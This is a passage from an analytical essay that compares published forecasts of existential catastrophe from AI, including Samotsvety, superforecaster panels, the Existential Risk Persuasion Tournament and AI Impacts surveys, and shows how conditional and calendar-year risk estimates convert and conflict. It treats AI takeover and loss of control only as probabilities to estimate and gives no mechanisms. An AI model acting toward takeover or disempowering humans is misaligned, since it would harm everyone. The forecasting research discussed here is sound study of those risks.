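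The two groups disagree much more about the risk if AGI arrives than about when it will arrive. Samotsvety's product for AGI by 2100 is 28%, which is 7.7 times the superforecasters' 3.6% (60% multiplied by 6%). Their timelines differ by a factor of only 1.2, while their conditional risks differ by a factor of 6.3. Samotsvety's question was broader and lacked the 2200 deadline, but that could hardly produce a sixfold difference. Even the subgroup's conditional risk of 23% was almost four times the superforecasters' 6%. Lifland thought his group's aggregate deserved more weight than a superforecaster aggregate, though he acknowledged his bias.

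### Catastrophes that come first

Samotsvety's 25% is not quite a calendar estimate, because the question asked for the probability of takeover "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". The clause removes the futures in which something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, happens before anyone develops APS systems. A takeover by such systems can't happen in those futures, so leaving them out raises the probability. To put them back, let C be the probability that another catastrophe comes first and prevents APS systems from being developed by 2100:

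**Calendar estimate = estimate barring an earlier catastrophe × (1 − C)**

If C is 5%, the 25% becomes 23.8%, and if C is 10%, it becomes 22.5%, so the correction moves the direct answer further from the product of 28%. Both factors in that product came from questions without the clause, so the 73% for AGI by 2100 should already allow for the chance that a catastrophe prevents AGI.

C is smaller than the total risk of other catastrophes, because many of them would come too late to prevent the AI. If the yearly hazard is 2% for the arrival of advanced AI and 0.2% for a catastrophe that would prevent it, the catastrophe considered alone would have a 14.4% chance of happening in the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. It would come before the AI in only 7.5% of futures, and the AI would arrive first in 74.6%.

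"Barring" can also mean two slightly different things. A forecaster may discard the futures in which a catastrophe comes first and give the probability of AI in the rest, which is 80.6% in this example. Multiplying that by 1 − C gives the correct 74.6%. Or the forecaster may imagine a world where such a catastrophe can't happen, in which the probability of AI is 79.0%. The same multiplication then gives 73.1%, which is slightly too low. The first probability is higher because the discarded futures are mostly ones in which AI would have come late. With competing risks this small, a difference of a point or two is minor compared with the other uncertainties.

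Samotsvety did not publish a value for C, and one can't be reliably inferred from its forecasts of 73% for AGI by 2100 and 81% for transformative AI barring an earlier catastrophe. The two questions differ in their milestones as well as in the catastrophe clause. Dividing 73 by 81 would imply that C is about 10%, and the subgroup's 77% and 86% give nearly the same result. But a forecaster who thinks AI could transform the world without meeting the AGI definition would give transformative AI the higher probability even if no other catastrophe were possible.

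The ranges also suggest that the clause is not the only difference. The highest answer for transformative AI was 99.5%, but no forecaster gave more than 80% for AGI. If the clause alone explained the gap, the forecaster who gave 99.5% would have to put the chance of an earlier catastrophe at about 20% or more.

*Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) provides further evidence that wording and opinion can move the figure as much as the clause about earlier catastrophes does. Four months after the first survey, eight of the group's forecasters gave AGI by 2100 an average probability of 81%, this time without the clause and with a new definition of AGI.

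It also reports that two forecasters put the chance of AGI ever arriving at only 80% to 90%, and that both attributed the shortfall to competing risks from other catastrophes. One of them had given a 78% chance of AGI by 2100, which should rise to between 87% and 98% if no such catastrophe occurs, assuming that any would strike before 2100.

The other forecaster noted that advanced AI could make such disasters more likely, for example if a government used it in nuclear command and control. Competing risks are therefore not entirely independent of AI. A nuclear war caused by a faulty AI system could count toward Samotsvety's 38%, which includes every existential catastrophe from AI, but not toward the 25%, because no AI would have taken over. If the war happened before APS systems existed, the "barring" clause would exclude it altogether. An analyst who treated it purely as a competing risk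 would then leave out a catastrophe caused by AI.

Events short of an existential catastrophe can also delay the AI without preventing it. Yagudin and colleagues reported an average 31% chance of AGI by 2030, but said this depended heavily on whether China blockaded or invaded Taiwan. They thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without such a conflict, though they were very unsure of that figure. A forecast with a clause that rules out only existential catastrophes still includes this kind of delay. The delay makes a large difference to an estimate for 2030 but probably little to one for 2100.

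### Newer timelines for the same conditional risks

Samotsvety updated only its forecasts of arrival dates. Keeping the 38% and raising the probability of arrival from 73% to 81% increases the product from 28% to 31%. The update changed the forecasts for earlier dates much more. In September 2022 the group gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042, but a straight line between its 2023 forecasts for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% for that date.

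Yagudin and colleagues attributed the change to further thought, time spent with new AI systems, and less reliance on general statistical arguments about how often technologies arrive. Part of the change may also come from the definition of AGI, which now meant passing a Turing test with hostile judges, in competition with a person of unusually broad knowledge who could consult experts. One commenter objected that judges might still be able to identify an AI already capable of taking over the world, and that an AI able to pass might pose no serious danger. Yagudin replied that the forecasters had followed the spirit of the definition instead of its exact wording. Following the spirit helps with odd cases, but makes it harder to know whether the 38% applies to the same AI.

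The product also depends on how the group's answers are combined. David Atkinson, who was adding the forecasts to a literature review by the research group Epoch, fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers before combining them. This gave an 89% chance of AGI by 2100, which would raise the product to 34%. But he used gamma distributions, which always reach 100% eventually, so they can't represent the views of the two forecasters who thought there was at least a 10% chance that AGI would never arrive. The fitting therefore removed a competing risk that those forecasters had deliberately included.

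Superforecasters' answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2047 and 80% by 2100. Good Judgment's 2023 group did not reach 40% until 2070. The two surveys defined AGI differently and did not necessarily include the same people. The newer probability of AGI by 2070 must lie between 40% and 80%, so if the 2023 group's 6% conditional estimate still applied, the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and leads to catastrophe by 2200 would now be between 2.4% and 4.8%. Earlier arrival would also leave more time for a catastrophe before 2070, so the probability of catastrophe by that year should rise by a larger proportion than this combined probability.

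## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: 2100, 2200 and AGI by 2070

Good Judgment's calendar estimate ran to 2070 and its conditional estimate to 2200, so the effect of the extra time can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the two questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a closer comparison. Its forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 implied a yearly risk that was far from constant. After the tournament ended, many of the participants estimated the probability of AGI by 2070 and the risk of extinction by 2100 and by 2200 if that happened.

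The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI or other existential risks. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for another round. Finally, the merged groups saw each other's forecasts and arguments and could revise once more.

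The institute could not reward forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict what other superforecasters and experts will answer and earn rewards for predicting it well. Hadshar reports that the top fifth on this measure gave lower risks of extinction from AI by 2100, with medians of 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, against 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. This is weak grounds for preferring the lower figures. The top fifth contained only five AI experts, and superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

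The conditional questions about extinction from AI come from a follow-up survey conducted between November 2022 and February 2023, not from the tournament itself. The survey offered no rewards for accuracy and involved no discussion. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, so some people may have known about it when they answered the conditional questions but not when they made their tournament forecasts.

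| Median answers | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 (tournament) | 0.225% | 2% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100, given AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, given AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| TAI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100, given TAI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, given TAI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

The survey defined AGI much as Beckstead did, as AI that can cheaply and fully replace human labour or that transforms the world as profoundly. Its threshold for TAI was 15% economic growth in a year. The answers come from 78 superforecasters and, depending on the question, 21 to 23 AI experts.

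The first row includes only tournament participants who also took the survey, which is why it differs from the full groups' 0.38% and 3%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, quotes a passage that puts the full group's 0.38% beside the survey's 1%, as if assuming AGI multiplied the risk by 2.6, but the multiplier was 4.4 among the people who answered both questions.

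### Worlds with and without AGI by 2070

The law of total probability provides a check on these answers. Either AGI arrives by 2070 or it does not, so the calendar estimate for 2100 must be the sum of two parts:

**P(extinction) = P(AGI) × P(extinction given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(extinction given no AGI)**

For the superforecasters, the first part is 13% × 1%, or 0.13%. Their calendar estimate is 0.225%, which leaves 0.095% for the 87% of futures in which AGI has not arrived by 2070. The risk in those futures is 0.095% / 0.87, or about 0.11%. For the AI experts, the first part is 1.2 percentage points of their 2% calendar estimate, and the remaining 0.8 points imply a risk of 1% if AGI has not arrived by 2070.

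| | Arrival by 2070 × risk given arrival | Left over from the calendar estimate | Implied risk by 2100 without arrival by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AGI | 0.13% | 0.095% | 0.11% |
| AI experts, AGI | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Superforecasters, TAI | 0.04% | 0.19% | 0.19% |
| AI experts, TAI | 0.45% | 1.55% | 1.8% |

Both groups' estimates pass the check, since a contradiction would have produced a negative remainder. But the simple product is about two-fifths lower than each group's calendar estimate if the milestone is AGI by 2070, and about four-fifths lower if it is TAI.

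Part of the remainder may come from AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100. If AGI arriving in that period carried the same 1% risk by 2100 and explained the superforecasters' whole remainder, its probability would have to be 9.5%, which would put the probability of AGI by 2100 at 22.5%. Any part of the remainder that late AGI doesn't explain would come from AI that never meets the definition of AGI. The tournament teams disagreed about how dangerous such AI could be. One team listed narrow AI systems that could contribute to catastrophes killing a tenth of humanity, including those used in war, with nuclear material or pathogens, or in critical systems such as energy and food supply. Another argued that a disaster on the scale of extinction would probably require AGI.

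The remainder is very uncertain because it is the difference between two small numbers. If the superforecasters had put AGI by 2070 at 20% instead of 13%, the implied risk without it would fall from 0.11% to 0.03%, and at 22.5% it would be zero. The inputs are also medians, which need not satisfy the law of total probability even when each person's answers do, as Good Judgment's results showed for products. So few experts answered that changing two or three answers could noticeably move a median.

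The two questions also differ in wording. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. According to Hadshar, the follow-up asked people to assume AGI by 2070 and give the probability of "human extinction", without naming a cause or giving further details. Read literally, that includes extinction from nuclear war or pandemics. The tournament's superforecasters had put the probability of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, so a literal reading of their conditional 1% would mean that AGI adds nothing to the total risk.

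Most respondents probably had AI in mind, because the question began with AGI. But the superforecasters' forecasts for all causes and for AI differ by roughly 0.6 percentage points. If that much of the 1% came from causes other than AI, the AI risk given AGI would be 0.4%. The first part of the sum would then fall to 0.05%, and the implied risk without AGI by 2070 would rise to 0.2%.

It is also odd that the AI experts gave a lower risk given TAI (3%) than given AGI (6%), since explosive growth suggests more powerful AI. If every future with TAI by 2070 also has AGI by then, their 20% chance of AGI includes a 15% chance of TAI. The futures with TAI contribute 0.45 percentage points of risk, out of 1.2 for all futures with AGI. The other 0.75 points must come from the 5% of futures with AGI but without explosive growth, where the risk would be 15%. That could make sense if extinction often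 comes before the economy has time to boom, because the TAI condition then leaves out many of the worst futures. The difference could also be an accident of using medians from 23 people.

### How the milestone changes the answer

An analyst who had only the tournament's calendar estimates would have to divide them by a probability that advanced AI arrives to get conditional risks. The same forecasters gave several such probabilities. One tournament question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives median probabilities that this happens by 2100 of 74.9% for the superforecasters who also took the survey and 87% for the AI experts. The forecasters gave much lower probabilities for AGI and TAI as the survey defined them, and dividing by those produces much higher conditional risks.

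| Arrival event | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: 0.225% divided by it | AI experts: probability | AI experts: 2% divided by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.9% | 0.3% | 87% | 2.3% |
| Labour-replacing AGI by 2070 | 13% | 1.7% | 20% | 10% |
| Growth above 15% (TAI) by 2070 | 3.8% | 5.9% | 15% | 13% |

The superforecasters' implied risk varies twentyfold across the rows, although their forecast of extinction by 2100 stays the same. Their direct answer for labour-replacing AGI was 1%. Dividing by 13% overstates that by 70%, because it attributes every catastrophe by 2100 to AGI that arrived by 2070. Dividing by 74.9% gives less than a third of their answer, because Bostrom's affirmation is a much easier milestone and has a later deadline.

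The superforecasters treated Bostrom's affirmation as a much easier threshold than labour-replacing AGI, giving the affirmation a 21% chance by 2050 but labour-replacing AGI only 13% by 2070. A straight line between their 2050 and 2100 forecasts gives the affirmation a 43% chance by 2070, more than three times the chance of labour-replacing AGI by the same year. If the 1% risk also applied to AGI in Bostrom's sense, arrivals by 2070 would contribute 0.43 percentage points to the risk of extinction by 2100, nearly double the superforecasters' total. Given the 43% estimate, the risk conditional on Bostrom's affirmation by 2070 can be at most 0.53%. The experts' answers lead to the same contradiction, because interpolating their forecasts gives 62%, and multiplying that by their 6% risk gives 3.7%, which exceeds their total of 2%.

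The two milestones plausibly differ by that much, since a philosopher might recognise a system as AGI while employers still needed people for most jobs. But definitions are not the only cause. Only five AI experts and about 30 superforecasters in the survey had answered the Bostrom question. Forecasters also answered differently when the survey changed the form of a question. About 26% of the superforecasters put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 38% agreed that AGI would arise within fifty years (by the end of 2072). Among experts of all kinds, the shares were 36% and 61%.

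The growth forecasts are inconsistent, because the chance of seeing growth above 15% by a given year can't fall as the year gets later. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the AI experts gave 15% and 5%. The 2070 question introduced such growth as "transformative AI", while the 2100 question mentioned only economic output, so many people may have responded to the label rather than the definition. Dividing the experts' 2% by their 5% for 2100 would give a 40% risk given transformative AI, about thirteen times their direct answer.

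The choice of milestone also affects why the two groups appear to disagree. Astral Codex Ten used the Bostrom question and concluded that nearly everyone expected AGI this century, so the main dispute was over whether it would cause a catastrophe. Labour-replacing AGI leads to a similar conclusion, because the AI experts thought it only 1.5 times as likely by 2070 as the superforecasters did, but six times as dangerous. With TAI, the groups differed more over its arrival than its danger, since the experts thought it 3.9 times as likely and three times as dangerous.

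Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried than most, offered an explanation that fits both patterns. He guessed, in an account that Alexander quotes, that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful AI would become. People can disagree about that even if they agree that something called AGI will exist by 2100. If a conversion starts from a loosely defined milestone, their disagreement will appear in their estimates of the conditional risk. With a more demanding milestone, more of it will appear in their estimates of when the milestone will be reached.

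### The extra century

Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk given AGI by 2070, from 1% to 3%, but raises the AI experts' estimate only from 6% to 7%. A third of the superforecasters' risk by 2200 therefore falls before 2100, compared with six-sevenths of the experts'. Ignoring the lag between AGI and extinction causes little error for the experts but a large one for the superforecasters. Multiplying the superforecasters' 3% by the 13% chance of AGI by 2070 gives 0.39%, which is larger than their whole calendar estimate for 2100.

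The answers can be converted into average yearly hazards. If AGI arrives between 2030 and 2070, 30 to 70 years remain before 2100.

| Given AGI by 2070 | Yearly hazard from arrival to 2100 | Yearly hazard, 2100–2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.014–0.034% | 0.020% |
| AI experts | 0.09–0.21% | 0.011% |

The superforecasters' hazard after 2100 falls within the range for the earlier period, so their answers are compatible with a state risk. The experts' hazard drops by a factor of at least eight after 2100, as it would under a step risk. The superforecasters' hazard is lower than the experts' before 2100 but about twice as high afterward.

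This contrast is only suggestive. The superforecasters may have used 1% and 3% as round numbers for "very low" and "low". The survey also didn't name AI as the cause, which matters more over a longer period because another century adds risk from nuclear war and other causes. If the 0.6 points of non-AI extinction risk in the tournament forecasts for 2100 continued at the same yearly rate, they would add about 0.8 points by 2200, or two-fifths of the superforecasters' increase. With TAI as the milestone, the experts' answers also look less like a single step, because they rise from 3% to 5%, which puts two-fifths of the extinction risk after 2100.

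The longer window also allows a comparison with Good Judgment's superforecasters, who had put the risk by 2200 given AGI by 2070 at 6%. That is twice the 3% in the tournament's follow-up, but it includes a drastic loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The groups differed more on timelines, putting the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40% in Good Judgment's final round and 13% in the follow-up. Multiplying each group's two probabilities gives 2.4% for Good Judgment and 0.39% for the follow-up. Timelines account for a factor of three in this sixfold difference, and conditional risks for a factor of two. An analyst therefore can't use a single arrival distribution to represent superforecasters as a class.

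### Checking the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these answers with the forecasts and finds that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Three of the AI outcomes were language models' scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

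| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results suggest that the 13% and 20% forecasts for AGI by 2070 are too low, because people who did not expect language models to improve this fast probably also put AGI too late. The evidence is indirect, since a model can win a mathematics medal without being able to replace human labour, and all four results reflect the same surprising burst of progress. Forecasts have since moved towards earlier arrival. Superforecasters' answers in the institute's 2026 survey implied at least a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, though under a different definition.

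A corrected AGI timeline could raise the superforecasters' calendar estimate for 2100, which is 0.225%. If their risks stay at 1% with AGI by 2070 and 0.11% without it, the total-probability formula gives 0.47% for a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and 0.82% for an 80% chance. Even certainty of AGI by 2070 would raise the estimate only to 1%, half the AI experts' original estimate.

The effect of shorter timelines also depends on the milestone. Alexander expected them to change the superforecasters' estimates little, since most superforecasters already thought AGI likely by 2100. This holds for the simple product with the Bostrom question, where raising the probability of arrival from 74.9% to 100% increases the calendar estimate by only a third. With labour-replacing AGI by 2070, raising the probability of arrival to 100% more than quadruples the estimate.

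An earlier arrival would also give a catastrophe more time to happen before 2100. At the superforecasters' hazard of 0.02% a year, bringing AGI forward by twenty years adds about 0.4 percentage points to their 1%. The experts' figure would change much less, because they expected most of the danger to come soon after arrival. So the benchmark results are relevant to the superforecasters' conditional estimate for 2100 because they affect the expected number of years between AGI's arrival and that deadline, even though they don't measure how dangerous AGI is in any given year.

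The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI progress, but the rest of the accuracy check gives little reason to trust the experts' 6% over the superforecasters' 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. It also divided the participants into quarters by accuracy and found no significant correlation between their short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. None of the resolved questions were about what happens after AGI arrives.

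More of the timeline can be tested in 2030, the first deadline in the forecasts of when Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would do so by then, and the AI experts gave 9%. If he does, the superforecasters' forecasts of when that milestone would arrive will look badly wrong. Their 1% risk of extinction by 2100 still won't automatically apply, because it is conditional on AI that can replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree.

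## Surveys of AI researchers: three wordings of the risk and two arrival dates

The tournament's estimates of extinction risk given AGI came from only about twenty AI experts. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has surveyed hundreds or thousands of AI researchers at a time since 2016. Samples that large make it possible to measure how much the answers, and therefore any estimates converted from them, depend on the wording of the questions.

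Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the largest of these surveys. In October 2023 they surveyed people who had published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals the year before. Of those they contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

### The risk questions

One question asked all respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

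Each respondent also answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause this, with no deadline. A quarter estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause it within 100 years. The other quarter estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it, also with no deadline. None of the three questions was conditional on HLMI arriving.

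| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Mean | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, given HLMI | 2,704 | 9% | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |
| The same, through loss of control, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |

The first row is an estimate conditional on the arrival of advanced AI, and the third is an estimate of the risk by 2123. The 14.4% is the survey figure that Grey and Segerie printed above their list of undated p(doom) estimates.

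### Do the answers come in a possible order?

Multiplying or subtracting medians can mislead, but checking which is higher is safe. If each person's answer to one question should be at least as high as their answer to another, then the first question's mean, median and share of answers above any threshold should be at least as high too. This also applies when randomly assigned groups answer the different questions, apart from chance differences between the groups.

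The deadline passes this test, since a longer period cannot lower the risk and the mean with no deadline is 1.8 percentage points above the mean for 100 years. That difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. If the difference is real, respondents expected about eight-ninths of the risk to fall within the first century. The tournament's AI experts similarly placed six-sevenths of the risk they forecast through 2200 before 2100.

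Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the probability of disaster by that route can't exceed the probability of disaster from AI overall. Yet the mean answer to the loss-of-control question is 3.2 points higher than for the general one. A gap of that size would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and the 2022 survey had a similar gap (20.5% against 15.7%). Describing a particular route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine. Psychologists call it the conjunction fallacy when people judge a detailed story more likely than the broader event that contains it.

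The medians exaggerate this gap. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% passes one half. The loss-of-control median is twice the general one because that share was 51% for the loss-of-control question and 47% for the general question.

The same jump happened in the fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median for the general question rose from 5% to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. With the three extinction wordings pooled, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with 47% in 2023.

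### A risk that is lower once HLMI is assumed

The most serious inconsistency for conversion is that the mean estimate of the risk within 100 years (14.4%) is higher than the mean estimate given HLMI (9%), a difference too large to be due to chance in samples of this size. If only HLMI could cause the catastrophe, the calendar estimate would be the risk given HLMI multiplied by the probability that HLMI arrives by the deadline, so it could not be the larger of the two. The medians are equal, which under the same assumption is possible only if respondents thought HLMI was nearly certain to arrive within the century or if the medians differ before rounding.

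Some respondents may have expected a catastrophe from AI less capable than HLMI. The HLMI question excludes those cases because humanity would be extinct before it could build HLMI. But even if HLMI were certain to arrive within 100 years and every catastrophe it caused happened in that time, less capable AI would have to contribute 5.4 of the 14.4 points, more than a third of the total.

The previous survey makes this explanation less likely. In 2022 the mean given HLMI was 14%, only 1.7 points below the mean for the general question with no deadline. In 2023 the gap was 7.2 points, even though respondents expected HLMI thirteen years sooner, which should have left less time for a catastrophe without it. The comparison is rough because only 149 people answered the general question in 2022.

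The two questions may also describe different outcomes. A person could expect AI to disempower humanity permanently and still class the result as "on balance bad", the HLMI category one step milder than "extremely bad". The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument gave only a 40% chance that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. But Grace and colleagues' journal version (2025) suggests that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined were extinction or something similar, because the two questions' medians are so close. That closeness is weak evidence, since the medians mostly land on 5% or 10%.

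The format of the questions is another likely cause. Dividing 100% among five outcomes requires respondents to think about the good ones, which giving a single probability of extinction does not. An undecided person might answer 50% to a lone question but would be unlikely to put 50% on one of five outcomes. The answers fit this explanation because they differ mainly at high probabilities. Nearly the same share of respondents gave at least 10% on the HLMI question (38%) as on the 100-year question (41%). But only about one in ten gave an "extremely bad" outcome of HLMI at least 25%, while at least a quarter of those asked about 100 years gave about 20% or more.

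Carelessness may also play a part. When dating milestones, 196 participants gave lower probabilities for later years, which is inconsistent because a milestone reached by one year has also been reached by every later year. Grace and colleagues removed those answers, but they had no such check for a single probability of extinction.

The reversal gives an analyst two incompatible figures for the risk given HLMI. The direct answer is 9%, but dividing the 14.4% by the probability of HLMI within 100 years gives at least 14.4%, and more if HLMI is not certain to arrive in that time.

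### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey has the same problem with arrival dates. Grace and colleagues asked about HLMI, which concerns tasks, and about the "full automation of labour", when unaided machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, they told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so HLMI should come at about the same time as full automation, or after it.

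| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap between the two dates is so large. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents considered when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. Some people may also have ignored the instruction to estimate when machines could replace workers, and instead estimated when workers would actually be replaced.

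The assumption about science can't explain much of the gap. The 2023 respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. A straight line between those points gives 15% by 2047, the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance. If disruption alone explained the gap, it would have to prevent full automation in about 70% of the futures in which automation would otherwise arrive by 2047.

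The dates also depend on whether people give years or probabilities. Half the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The others gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance by 2040, 17 years away, and the second group's implied a 50% chance by 2057, 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines the two with equal weight, because nobody knows which format is more accurate. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced later dates when people gave probabilities.

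One other result supports the HLMI date over the one for full automation. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extrapolating from their answers gives a median of 19 years to human-level performance in a given area, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation. This method ignores acceleration, and progress is easier in a single area than in all of them.

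### Converting the 9%

The table shows how the choice of arrival date changes a calendar estimate. Its estimates are the simple product of the mean risk given HLMI and the probability of reaching each milestone by the deadline, using the 2023 survey with linear interpolation between reported dates. Those dates stop at a 50% chance, so for later deadlines the HLMI column gives the possible range.

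| Deadline | HLMI by then | 9% multiplied by it | Full automation by then | 9% multiplied by it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2037 | 30% | 2.7% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 2047 | 50% | 4.5% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 2100 | 50–100% | 4.5–9% | 42% | 3.8% |
| 2116 | 50–100% | 4.5–9% | 50% | 4.5% |

The estimated risk by 2047 is more than three times as high if arrival means HLMI rather than full automation. The ratio shrinks for later deadlines and is at most two by 2116. Using the median risk of 5% instead of the mean lowers the two estimates for 2047 to 2.5% and 0.8%, so estimates from the same survey range from 0.8% to 4.5%.

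The effect of supplying years or probabilities is easier to see if we fix the risk and compare dates. A 4.5% risk corresponds to a 50% chance of arrival. People who supplied years reached that chance in 2040, and people who supplied probabilities reached it in 2057. For full automation, the 50% date is 2116.

The HLMI date belongs with the 9%, because both questions use the same definition. The 4.5% for 2047 is still probably too high. The arrival question, like Carlsmith's timelines premise, is about feasibility, but the risk question assumes that HLMI exists, and developers might not build it even if they could. The arrival question also assumes that science continues without disruption, which makes the 50% too high for a calendar estimate, as the clause about earlier catastrophes did for Samotsvety's 25%.

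The 9% has no deadline either, and other answers in the survey suggest that a catastrophe could come long after HLMI. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. If the catastrophe requires AI that capable, then in many of the cases where HLMI arrives by 2047 and a catastrophe follows, the catastrophe would come decades after 2047.

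### Are the answers stable enough to use?

Critics see the conflicting dates as a sign that respondents did not think their answers through. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey* (2024), called the gap between HLMI and full automation the weirdest part of the survey. He asked whether researchers really expected several generations to pass between AI that does everything better than people and AI that could take over every job. Breezy Scroll's *ai researchers suggest a 5 probability of human extinction* quotes Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University as saying that such polls "don't have a good track record" of predicting AI breakthroughs.

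Estimates of the risk given HLMI have also varied between surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a median of 5% for an "extremely bad" outcome in a 2016 survey, and AI Impacts found the same median in 2022 and 2023. But *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a median of 2% from a 2019 survey that gave a similar group of researchers the same five outcomes. With the same timeline, using 2% instead of 5% would reduce the calendar risk by more than half.

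The most extreme case of instability comes from a study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues discuss. College graduates estimated existential risk from AI. One group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than the other graduates'. If AI researchers reacted even slightly like this, the choice of arrival date would be a minor source of error.

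Katja Grace, who led all four surveys, replies to such criticism in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She doubts that people who write 5% mean a tiny number, because anyone who thought the chance was 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and she argues that those answers can't all be attempts to express minuscule risks. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines give risks similar to or somewhat higher than those given by other researchers. If reflection on rare events usually lowered people's estimates, she says, their figures would probably be lower. She also notes that, to her knowledge, researchers have observed the lightning result only once, and that answers given after such examples aren't necessarily more accurate.

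Grace agrees that experts answer inconsistently and that their forecasts are rough. She says her team varies the wording to see which findings don't depend on it. She defends the finding that the median researcher gives at least a 5% chance to extinction or something comparable. This holds for all four wordings and among respondents who have hardly thought about the subject.

Grace's finding is a good answer to people who say that AI researchers aren't worried, but it helps little with conversion. The finding requires only that the low end of the answers hold up across the wordings, whereas converting one kind of estimate to another depends on the differences between the wordings, which are sometimes in the wrong direction.

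Grace's use of the ordering rule has this problem. She reasons that if the median is 5% within 100 years, the median for all time must be at least 5%. The loss-of-control question had a median of 10%, so the same rule would put the median for the general risk at 10% or more. But researchers who were asked about the general risk directly in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

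## Estimates whose clock starts when the AI arrives

None of the extinction questions in the surveys of AI researchers covered how soon after the arrival of HLMI a catastrophe would come. Some forecasters do give a time frame, counted in years from the arrival of advanced AI. To convert their estimates into figures for 2040 or 2100, a reader needs to know which event they count from and how the risk is distributed over the following years.

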